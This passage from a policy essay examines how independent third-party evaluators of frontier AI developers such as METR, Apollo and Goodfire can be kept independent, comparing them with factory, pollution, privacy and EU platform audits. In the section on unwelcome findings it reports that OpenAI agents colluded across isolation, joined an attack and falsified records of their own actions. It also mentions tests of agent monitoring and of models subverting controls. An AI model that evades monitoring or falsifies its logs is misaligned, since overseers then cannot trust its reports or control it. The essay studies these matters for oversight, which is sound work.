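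This power did not work entirely in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. After METR raised questions about the data and noted that the records were incomplete, OpenAI supplied more complete records and invited the team back twice, for a total of six days. A developer has a reason to fill gaps in the evidence if the evaluator can report those gaps publicly.

### Jobs and shares

Individual researchers can also have something to gain from the company they assess. An evaluation organisation may refuse every fee while one of its researchers hopes to work for that company. Factory auditors rarely have much to gain from working at the factory, but AI developers recruit from the same small pool as evaluation organisations and can pay far more.

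Suppose a job at a developer would be worth \$300,000 more to an evaluator than staying where she is, and a harsh report would cut her chance of an offer by five percentage points. The harsh report then has an expected cost to her of \$15,000. That is three times the \$5,000 in the earlier example of an auditor who might lose a client, even though the evaluator's employer has no financial tie to the developer. The size of the effect depends on whether companies hold critical reports against job applicants. They might instead value a researcher who found a serious flaw, which would give her an incentive to look harder.

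At least one evaluator has assessed a company while discussing a job with it. This person worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic's work on automating AI research. METR appears to have disclosed this itself, since the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, who drew attention to it, links to the disclosures in METR's own report. Apollo's recusal rule might have kept that person off the assessment, depending on whether a possible job counts as a financial interest.

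### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations including METR and Transluce, promotes independent evaluation. In 2026 it published an open letter on the conditions under which embedded evaluators should work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes one of these conditions, that frontier developers should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent", and notes that embedding evaluators resembles stationing resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors, however, work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a plant cannot refuse to have them back.

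The Forum's more detailed rules are in AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages on the minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), so evaluators helped write the rules for their own independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the standard and sets out what it requires on money and staff:

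- The system provider, meaning the company whose AI is under evaluation, did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- The evaluator disclosed any equity stake that a competitor of the provider holds in it.
- The evaluator stated whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the provider or a direct competitor.

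Only the rule on control forbids a relationship outright. The others concern disclosure, which lets readers discount a report but does not make it more accurate. METR has published AEF-1's checklist with some of its reports. An evaluator could answer every question on it truthfully and still have close ties to the industry, which is Bak-Coleman's main complaint.

Bak-Coleman's best-documented criticism is that staff move from AI companies to evaluators. Scientific journals usually ask about recent as well as present interests, and PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The AEF-1 question covers only simultaneous employment. He cites Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credits Cunningham for work on evaluations and infrastructure, but its checklist does not mention his previous job. Another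 researcher consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

This criticism is right about AEF-1's checklist but overstated for the standard as a whole. A recent job at the company is plainly a potential conflict of interest, so the standard's general duty to disclose could cover it. But that duty leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant, and a specific question about jobs held in the past four years would take that decision away. Adding the question would be easy because it would require only disclosure and would not stop METR from hiring people who know how the companies work. A past job also does not always make an evaluator lenient, since someone who left OpenAI in frustration might be harder on it than a stranger.

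Ownership by a competitor is a smaller problem. AEF-1's disclosure duty would cover Goodfire's link to Anthropic if Anthropic still holds its shares, and Bak-Coleman accepts that the public record does not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A stake of this kind would probably make an evaluator too harsh on the auditee or careless with its secrets, whereas payment by the auditee encourages leniency. OpenAI could weigh that risk because Goodfire had announced the investment more than a year earlier. The arrangement would be more worrying if two developers each controlled the other's evaluator and both understood that leniency would be returned. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1's rule on control would not by itself forbid this.

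Bak-Coleman also reports that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. The head of Guidelight, a Forum member, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a source of METR's pooled donations. A METR board member was previously a founding adviser of Transluce. Bak-Coleman mapped these ties with extensive help from AI and invites corrections, so the individual links deserve checking, but the overall pattern is not in serious doubt.

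AEF-1's rule on control does not cover donors who own shares in frontier companies, because a shareholder in OpenAI, for example, is not OpenAI itself. METR's ban on donations from frontier companies' employees, as worded, does not cover them either unless they also work there. The general duty of disclosure might, but an evaluator may not know about a donor's private shareholdings. Bak-Coleman is therefore right that an evaluator's published list of funders may not show which of them would lose money from a damaging report.

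He offers no example of such a donor distorting an evaluation. He compares the evaluators with a foundation that the tobacco company Philip Morris funded directly, whereas AI evaluators' donors are individuals and charities that may own some shares in AI companies. A person who owns a little of an AI company and gives money to investigate its dangers has mixed motives. Many of these donors give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may be more inclined to reward alarming findings than reassuring ones. Their funding may also lead evaluators to focus on extreme risks over everyday ones, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, even if no single report is false.

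His criticism that AEF-1 cannot deal with future access is the hardest to answer. Access is neither organisational nor financial control in the ordinary sense. An evaluator could disclose that it hopes for another invitation, as METR did in its footnote, but nearly every evaluator that works inside companies hopes for one, so the disclosure would not help a reader choose between them. Recusal would also fail, because it would leave almost nobody to do the evaluation. No conflict-of-interest policy, including a better-drafted AEF-1, can solve this while developers decide whom to admit.

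### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on its employees, who know which monitoring system failed last month and which documents to ask for. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

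Balesni and Korbak both said OpenAI had cited their contact with outside safety organisations when it dismissed them. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the evaluator METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that the dismissals would make employees afraid to raise concerns or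 work closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking about safety. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it wrote in a statement of 9 October, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three fired researchers had described in an open letter. It added that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations and that it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

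OpenAI denies that it dismissed the three researchers for raising concerns, but it does not say that their contact with evaluators was irrelevant to the dismissals. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported from people familiar with the matter that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said that the misconduct went further. Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide whether the three broke a reasonable rule, an unclear one or none.

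Whoever is right, an engineer at OpenAI now knows that colleagues who dealt with METR lost their jobs, and that the company considered some of what they did a breach. Unless she knows exactly what counts as a breach, she will be safest saying less. The three told OpenAI's safety leadership that their former colleagues were already becoming more cautious. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR in November, but that month's agreements limited assessors' conversations with staff.

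The dismissed researchers had options that coached or frightened factory workers lack. They could write to the company's safety committee, post their account to a large audience and expect reporters to follow it up. Their skills are also in demand elsewhere.

In one respect, though, an AI company can discourage candour more easily than a factory can. A factory manager who sacks a seamstress for telling an inspector about a locked exit has no respectable reason to give. An AI developer has secrets that rivals and criminals want, and it may rightly dismiss an employee who leaks them. But evaluators need to hear some of those secrets, so outsiders can have trouble telling whether an employee was dismissed for leaking or for being candid with evaluators. This also makes it hard for an honest company to clear its name. Written rules on what employees may tell evaluators would protect both employees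 and companies better than trust does.

### Unwelcome findings

Evaluators reply to these doubts by pointing to their reports. METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome to the companies it depends on, and its reputation rests on publishing such findings.

The Hugging Face report is one example. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it assessed contained some successful, small-scale falsification. This is awkward for OpenAI, which relies on such records to supervise its agents. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement, and it limited METR's public report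 to thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private report had over a hundred. METR says OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

The attack was already public when METR arrived, so a whitewash would have been risky for both of them. METR's review of Anthropic's safety case earlier in the year is a better test, because no scandal had drawn attention to the subject. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automating research. Most of the company's tests for this ability had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

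METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that evidence inadequate. Anthropic had asked employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so it could mean 1% or 49%. Five people had at first given higher answers, and Anthropic had followed up to clarify what they meant. METR warned that such follow-ups could push people towards reassuring answers, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. One of the five never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic had reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

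Anthropic was expected to correct that statement, and METR updated its review to reflect the change. METR (2026) published both versions in May and recommended the original, which contains the criticism. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated a field of research during months of public use.

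Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not, and it requested no redactions. METR was also allowed to say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never been published. In October Anthropic gave METR the most extensive access that any outside evaluator has announced, and in November OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR despite the August report. Judging by this record, the added chance of losing a client after an adverse report, r, has been low for METR.

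The two cases involve one well-known evaluator, METR, so they support only a limited conclusion. Both companies were under public pressure to show that they welcomed scrutiny, and dropping METR would have been embarrassing. A company could drop a smaller, lesser-known evaluator with less public attention. Neither report recommended holding back a model, so neither shows what would happen to an evaluator whose findings threatened a launch worth billions of dollars. Published reports also can't show what evaluators left out.

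Refusing fees has a benefit that the older audit systems lacked, because it probably makes L, the loss from exposure, larger for METR than for a certifier of the same size. A discredited certifier may keep clients who only need a pass, but METR's donors are paying for findings they can believe, and they would have good reason to leave if somebody exposed a danger that METR had covered up. This protection against cover-ups depends on q, the chance of exposure, and a false reassurance about an AI system may be very hard to expose.

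The factory and Gujarat studies hint that who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays, and this part of the older lesson carries over best to AI. METR refuses fees, but developers can still choose their evaluators, decide what to show them and decline to invite them back. Refusing fees is still worthwhile because it removes one reason to please the developer and gives METR backers who want accurate reports.

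Familiarity, which makes even government inspectors more lenient, also affects AI evaluators. Embedded evaluators spend months among the people whose work they judge, and many share those people's worries and professional background. METR's standing as a near-colleague at Anthropic should give it information that a formal interview would miss, but may also make it harder for METR to conclude that a colleague's safety argument has failed.

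## What changes when the auditees are a few very powerful companies?

An evaluator that has a dispute with a frontier AI developer has few other developers to work with. Six companies signed the White House Accord, and one of them, Nvidia, is better known for its chips than for its models. Social audit firms, by contrast, work in a market of tens of thousands of factories, most of them easy to replace. A brand that learns of locked exits at one factory can place its next order with another supplier. Similarly, Verra could reject 37 rice projects and keep more than 2,000 other projects on its register.

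No customer has that kind of power over an AI developer. A bank that has built its software around one company's model can move to a competitor, but only with effort, and the competitor may be no safer. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed insurers, government purchasers and investors as groups that could press developers to accept audits. An insurer can refuse cover, which would hurt the developer. Government pressure is less certain, because an agency that wants the most capable model has the same few suppliers to choose from as everyone else.

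### An auditor with six possible clients

The incentive condition, r × V > q × L, shows how small numbers affect an auditor who lives on fees. Suppose the auditor has N clients, each worth V, and all the others would leave if somebody exposed a false report. L is then (N − 1) × V. V cancels out, and lying pays when

q < r ÷ (N − 1)

If r is 0.5 and the auditor has 100 other clients, lying is profitable when the chance of exposure is below 0.5%, as in the earlier example. With five other clients the threshold is 10%, and with only one it is 50%. Outsiders would have to expose one in ten false reports for financial incentives alone to keep an auditor with six clients honest. Higher fees would not help, because V is no longer in the condition. An evaluator such as METR, which takes no fees and could lose its donors, has more at stake than this calculation includes.

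An auditor with six equal clients would get about 17% of its income from each, more than many financial auditors are allowed to earn from a single client. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below a 15% cap and at least eleven to stay below 10%. A large accountancy firm could meet either cap by auditing AI developers as a sideline.

Random assignment of auditors, which the Gujarat researchers used, would be less effective with so few companies and evaluators. Suppose four qualified evaluators are assigned to six developers by a yearly draw. An evaluator that wrote a harsh report about one developer would have a 58% chance of being assigned to it again within three years, and would then need the cooperation of the same people. A draw would still stop the developer from picking a lenient evaluator, which would be useful even with a single auditee. But six companies are too few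 to show whether the new arrangement had improved the audits.

A powerful auditee can also bargain over what the auditor does. A logging company that wants FSC's label signs a standard licence and accepts principles that it can influence only as one participant among many. In contrast, a contract with OpenAI fixed the claims, models, periods and staff for Apollo's assessment, and the signatories of the Accord will write the first standards for their own controls.

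Few of the companies audited in forest and factory certification are as powerful as frontier AI developers. Two other audit systems, one American and one European, have covered some of the world's largest technology companies.

### Facebook and its privacy assessor

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement order, finalised in 2012, required the company to run a privacy programme and to have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. FTC staff had to approve the assessor. Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the four largest accountancy firms.

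PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls in the two years to February 2017 were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. In December 2015, Facebook had learned from a newspaper that an academic's quiz app had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the data of up to 87 million people might have been involved, most of them friends of people who had installed the app. The app had gathered most of the data before the period PwC assessed, but Facebook's handling of the discovery fell within it. The public learned the scale of the affair in 2018 from journalists and a whistleblower.

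PwC judged Facebook's controls against the privacy programme that Facebook's own management had described, much as an AI evaluator might check a developer against its own safety policy. Such an assessor can find that a listed control does not work, but has little reason to report that needed controls are missing. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had not vetted outside app developers properly and had enforced its rules against them unevenly, depending partly on how much money they brought in. PwC submitted its report to the FTC, which released a redacted version in 2018 after freedom-of-information requests. The unredacted parts do not make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

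Dependence on the fee is a weak explanation here. PwC had thousands of clients and could have lost Facebook's work without much damage. By DeAngelo's reasoning, a firm this large should have been among the hardest to influence.

In 2019 the FTC imposed a \$5 billion penalty on Facebook, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and a new order that took effect in 2020. Facebook still chooses and pays the assessor, but the FTC can now remove the assessor as well as approve it. The assessor must base its conclusions on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, not mainly on what Facebook's management tells it. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the assessor reports every quarter to a privacy committee of the board.

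The rule about management's word probably matters most, since the FTC could already veto the assessor. In May 2023 the FTC announced that the assessor working under the new order had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme, and it proposed tighter restrictions as a result. Comparing one company before and after a scandal can't prove that the new rules caused the franker report, because a different firm did the work, the programme was new, and everyone involved knew that the regulator was watching. But the reporting changed in the direction the FTC wanted, even though the company still paid the assessor.

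Meta, formerly Facebook, rejected the FTC's allegations and sued, arguing that the agency's procedure was unconstitutional. A garment factory that disliked an audit would be very unlikely to challenge the legal basis of the body that ordered it.

### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission decides which services qualify and enforces these duties. It has designated 28 services so far, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission added ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 because it can search the web, and OpenAI must meet the strictest duties for it from January 2027.

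Those duties include a yearly audit under Article 37 of the Act, so OpenAI will soon be legally required to have one, whether or not it keeps its promise to the White House. The audit should cover ChatGPT as a service to people in Europe, which leaves out much of how OpenAI trains its models and uses them internally.

Article 37 sets up a client-pays system with safeguards. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services on the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must stop after ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor relevant data, access to premises and answers to questions, whereas in AI access depends on an invitation. The European Commission receives the report, and the platform must publish a response to any recommendations.

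For *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) read all 19 reports from the first round of audits in 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the four largest accountancy firms, wrote 17 of them. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) had warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that the habits of traditional auditors could erode the law's aims. Albert found evidence of this in the audits of Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, such as the spread of illegal goods or harm to children. Most auditors checked that the platform had a documented process and that its paperwork was in order. Three of them advised a platform to write a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not judge whether any feature already launched had needed one.

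Auditors gave no opinion on these two articles for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which the Commission was investigating. The European Contact Group, an industry group that includes the big audit firms, had advised members to give no opinion in many such cases because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. That is plausible, and a financial auditor might well be cautious for the same reason. But the policy means that companies under investigation often get no audit opinion where there is most reason to want one.

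### The auditor that X replaced

FTI Consulting, which is outside that group's consensus, audited the social network X in the first round and was the only auditor to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce risks. It found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation systems and advertising affected these risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but could not produce it.

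X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation, and then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. Albert points out that the law does not require a platform to keep its auditor and that other European audit rules make companies change theirs periodically. X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, but the sequence fits the incentive condition, and nothing in Article 37 prevented it.

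The same round also gives a rough estimate of r, the added chance of losing a client after an adverse report. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by the second round. At most two of the 18 services with negative conclusions left, or 11%, and some of that would be ordinary turnover. This figure applies to mild criticism, since most of the negative conclusions concerned procedures, and the one auditor that condemned a platform's core risk management lost that client.

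FTI has kept at least one client it criticised. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the latest round, part of which was still unpublished on 1 December 2026. Pornhub again refused to verify users' ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

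### Audit opinions and the Commission's decisions

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the fullest count for the second round of audit reports, published in late 2025. KPMG audits platforms under the Act, so it has an interest in how the system looks, but its figures are not especially flattering. Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, although they found against the platform on only 6% of individual obligations.

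The two results are compatible because one failure is usually enough to prevent a positive overall opinion. A service with 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each has a 95% chance of failing at least one. The overall opinion therefore hardly distinguishes a platform with one late notice from one with serious faults.

Auditors were toughest on precise rules. They failed 43% of services on the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it. On the duty to reduce risks to society, they failed 9%, passed 73% with or without comments, and reached no conclusion on 17%.

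The results for individual platforms are odder. Wikipedia had the highest share of negative findings in the second round, while X had no negative findings on any individual obligation. X's auditor, BDO, still gave it a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open, even though the audit was supposed to inform the Commission.

The table sets the opinions beside what the Commission has done since.

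| Service | Auditors' opinions | Commission's action |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | FTI: negative on assessing and reducing risk. BDO: no conclusion where the Commission was investigating | €120 million fine in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties |
| **Temu** | No published report by December 2025 | €200 million fine in May 2026 over its risk assessment |
| **AliExpress** | KPMG: no opinion on assessing and reducing risk in the first round | €550 million fine in July 2026 for failing to assess and reduce risk |
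| **Facebook and Instagram** | No opinion on assessing and reducing risk in the first round; no overall opinion in the second | Preliminary finding in December 2026 that Meta had not dealt adequately with scam advertisements |

These three fines are the only ones so far, against 20 preliminary findings of a breach (inSüdthüringen, *Soziale Medien*). In two of the three cases, no auditor had published a verdict on the conduct the Commission punished. AliExpress's fine covered its conduct until at least June 2025 (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*), including the period on which KPMG had declined to judge the company. AliExpress calls the fine disproportionate and is considering its options. Temu's fine concerned its risk assessment, and it must now carry out a new analysis that includes measures of whether its precautions work (The Brussels Times, *EU forces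 Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*).

The Meta case shows that a problem can persist when auditors stay silent about it. The Commission found that the risk from scam advertisements had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk reports, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). Some of the advertisements used AI-made images of public figures to promote fake investments. Meta can still contest the finding.

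Some of the Commission's other findings needed no special expertise. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that people had to click 11 to 20 times to reach the right tool for reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram, before Meta promised to cut this to two. Any auditor could have counted the clicks, but KPMG lists the two services among those with the largest share of obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion.

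A Commission decision does not prove that an audit was wrong, because the Commission applies its own reading of a new law, has more time, and can demand documents that an auditor may not see. It is also slow, and had still not decided its case on X's risk management two years after opening it in December 2023. The Commission told reporters that its decisions must survive in court, which is a real constraint when defendants are this rich. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, adds that the American government is pressing Europe to enforce the law less. Certifiers of Indonesian timber do not usually face such pressure from a client's government.

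Vergnolle also describes a more basic problem, which is that X decided for itself which services its risk reports would cover. None of its first three annual reports assessed Grok, the chatbot built into the network, although users could ask it to alter photographs of real people. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok undress people in photographs, which produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Loblaw similarly chose an audit that left out the building's structure, but in X's case the law already required the platform to assess the risks of its service and related systems.

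### How closely outsiders can watch a few companies

An audit of one of the 28 services attracts far more attention than an audit of one of the 62,564 factories. Scott and Jahangir's publication, Tech Policy Press, has built a library that lets anyone search the platforms' risk assessments and audit reports with an AI assistant. Academics, lawyers and campaigners have gone through the reports one by one. X's change of auditor was the subject of an article within weeks, whereas there is no public record when a factory replaces a strict auditor with a lax one.

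Attention alone has not changed much, though. Critics could read the platforms' own risk assessments but had no means of improving them. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-rights group, analysed three rounds of the assessments and concluded in *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) that, in their present form, they are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe made recommendations after the first set of reports, then compared it with the second. EPD's *The Digital Services Act* reports no meaningful change in how platforms described and dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

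Having few auditees also makes constant inspection affordable. METR has six people at Anthropic. A team that size at each of the Accord's six signatories would take 36 people, while one resident in every factory under amfori BSCI would take about 375,000. A regulator could pay for 36 inspectors if it could find them.

In older industries, states have tended to do this auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine audit systems, including nuclear cybersecurity and aircraft. Public bodies did more of the auditing where a few firms dominated the market and the risks were severe, uncertain and costly to check. The researchers reason that public bodies expand slowly, which matters less when there are few firms to audit.

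Stein and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Nuclear energy scores 1,500, which they count as high. Six AI developers with equal shares would score about 1,670, and six with unequal shares would score more. By this measure, frontier AI is at least as suited to public inspection as nuclear power. But they describe who does the auditing in each industry without measuring how well it works, and they consider AI's place on the scale of risk unclear. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models, and that private firms under public supervision audit companies' management and security.

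### Where the older record misleads

Hidden failure is less of a danger in audits of a few AI developers than in forest and factory audits, at least where reports are public. Ali Enterprises' certificate came from a subcontractor whose practices few outsiders knew, in a country with many similar factories. If one of six AI developers replaced a critical evaluator with a friendlier one, journalists would probably notice, and the developer would have to explain the switch to them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept working with METR after unwelcome reports. This protection depends on publication, which the Accord does not require.

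Acting on a bad audit is harder when the company is very powerful than older certification cases suggest. FSC could cut ties with Schweighofer, and a brand can stop buying from a factory. The Commission fined AliExpress and asked it for a plan, but AliExpress stayed open. Few governments would want to shut down a model that businesses and public offices depend on, and developers know this when they read an auditor's report.

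Audit errors also have different consequences when there are so few audits. If 5% of audits wrongly pass the auditee, a scheme covering 1,000 factories will wrongly pass about 50, and a buyer can at least plan for that. With the same error rate, six audits a year would all be right in about three years out of four. In the other year, at least one company whose systems millions of people use would pass an audit it should have failed.

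Factory auditors more often erred by passing a bad site than by declining to give a verdict. Auditors of powerful companies may decline instead, because they fear that a regulator will contradict them or that the company will sue. California is already suing OpenAI over its safety record. An auditor who followed the European Contact Group's reasoning could cite that case as a reason to give no opinion on the disputed practices.

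## Are there enough people who can audit a frontier AI developer?

Few people can audit a frontier AI developer. Brundage and colleagues put the full-time staff of organisations that specialise in this work at a few hundred in late 2025. Factory auditors are much easier to find. In 2015 several large inspection firms carried out more than 25 audits at the Hansae factory in Vietnam, about one every two weeks. With so many auditors available, factory auditors competed on price, which left less time for each visit and weakened the audits. Rushing to end the shortage of AI auditors could cause the same problem.

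### What cheap audits leave out

A factory that needs a certificate gains nothing from a careful audit, and its customers cannot tell from the certificate how careful the auditor was. Audit firms therefore compete on price, and the easiest way to cut costs is to spend less time on site. As a result, a firm offering three days loses the job to one offering half a day, auditors told Human Rights Watch.

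In Gujarat, the average disclosed fee for a pollution audit was only about 60% of the cost of properly auditing a textile plant. The state's rules on auditors' certificates and workloads did not prevent such low fees, because a certified auditor with few clients could still skip the measurements.

Audit firms can also save money by training their auditors less. If training caused the difference that Short and colleagues found, using a team whose best-trained auditor had taken four fewer courses would reduce findings about as much as having the factory pay for the audit instead of the brand.

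AI assessments get far more time. In March 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that a METR staff member had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. The table compares this with other audits, assuming that evaluators work full-time, five days a week.

| Audit | Auditors' time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory audit sold on price** | Half a day to three days on site | Pay, hours, safety and treatment of workers at one factory |
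| **Pollution audit in Gujarat** | About three days on site a year | Waste water and chimney gases at one plant |
| **In-depth investigation of an Asian manufacturer** | 100 staff-days | Working conditions, with interviews away from work and visits to dormitories |
| **METR's test at Anthropic** | About 15 staff-days | Part of the company's monitoring of its agents |
| **METR and Redwood Research's test at OpenAI** | About 30 staff-days | The company's monitoring of its agents |
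| **Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI** | About 500 staff-days | Four claims about whether models subvert controls |

A factory auditor checks a whole workplace quickly and superficially, while Apollo will spend five times as long on four claims as investigators spent on the entire case of the Asian manufacturer. AI evaluators may well give reliable answers to the few questions they take on, but there are so few evaluators that other questions about the same company go unexamined.

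### How many evaluators there are

METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC (2026). It therefore grew by at most about 43% a year. In late November, its website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. The six people METR has placed at Anthropic are equivalent to about a quarter of its technical staff.

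Placing a six-person team at each of the six signatories of the White House Accord would take 36 people. METR could not supply that many, but a field of a few hundred could, so there are probably enough evaluators for small teams at every signatory. Deeper audits would strain the supply. If the field has 300 specialists and half of them are busy with research or have ties to the companies, the remaining 150 could form a team of 25 for each company, but nobody would be left to investigate an accident or test a new model.

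Existing assessments are also unevenly spread across companies. METR lists eight assessments of particular companies' models or practices for March to November 2026, six at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. METR's Frontier Risk Report also covered Google and Meta, but the other signatories are starting with much less experience of outside scrutiny.

Donors have responded to the shortage faster than METR has been able to hire. METR received \$13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around \$71 million over the previous six months, CNBC reports. The two figures are not directly comparable, since donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative, raised about \$17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That commitment exceeded the total contributions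 METR reported for that year.

Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded a non-profit called AVERI in January 2026 to promote frontier AI audits, though it does not carry them out. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AVERI sought \$13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about \$460,000 per person per year. At that rate, the \$71 million would support about 50 people for three years, which is roughly METR's present size.

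METR's costs are probably higher, because its job advertisements have offered salaries of up to \$503,000. In an appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that fundraising partly limited METR's recruitment. But according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, she also told Business Insider that METR had struggled to hire enough researchers despite raising substantial funds, and that the problem was talent rather than money. Both statements could be true if more money helps METR match a developer's offer but does little to increase the number of people worth hiring.

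Developers can outbid any charity, and they can also try to buy the evaluator. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than \$5 billion. That price would have been about 70 times METR's commitments over six months. Goodfire reportedly declined.

### Experts inside the companies

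A 2026 Fortune article supporting the FRONTIER Act argues that technical talent isn't what is missing, and mentions METR among the organisations that have it. The article also acknowledges that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Both points can be true if enough people understand these systems but most of them work for the companies being audited.

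Hiring evaluators away from AI companies would increase their supply, but also their ties to the industry. According to Tech Policy Press, former employees of AI companies often cannot sell their shares until some time after they leave. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Such a rule would be a minor inconvenience in a profession with tens of thousands of members, but in a field of a few hundred it could rule out many of the best candidates, since recent inside knowledge is one of the things that makes them useful.

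Evaluators also need good security, which is expensive for a small organisation. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Its members would benefit from a reason to limit access, so its view is not neutral, but the concern is real. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, and every new evaluator would need similar defences.

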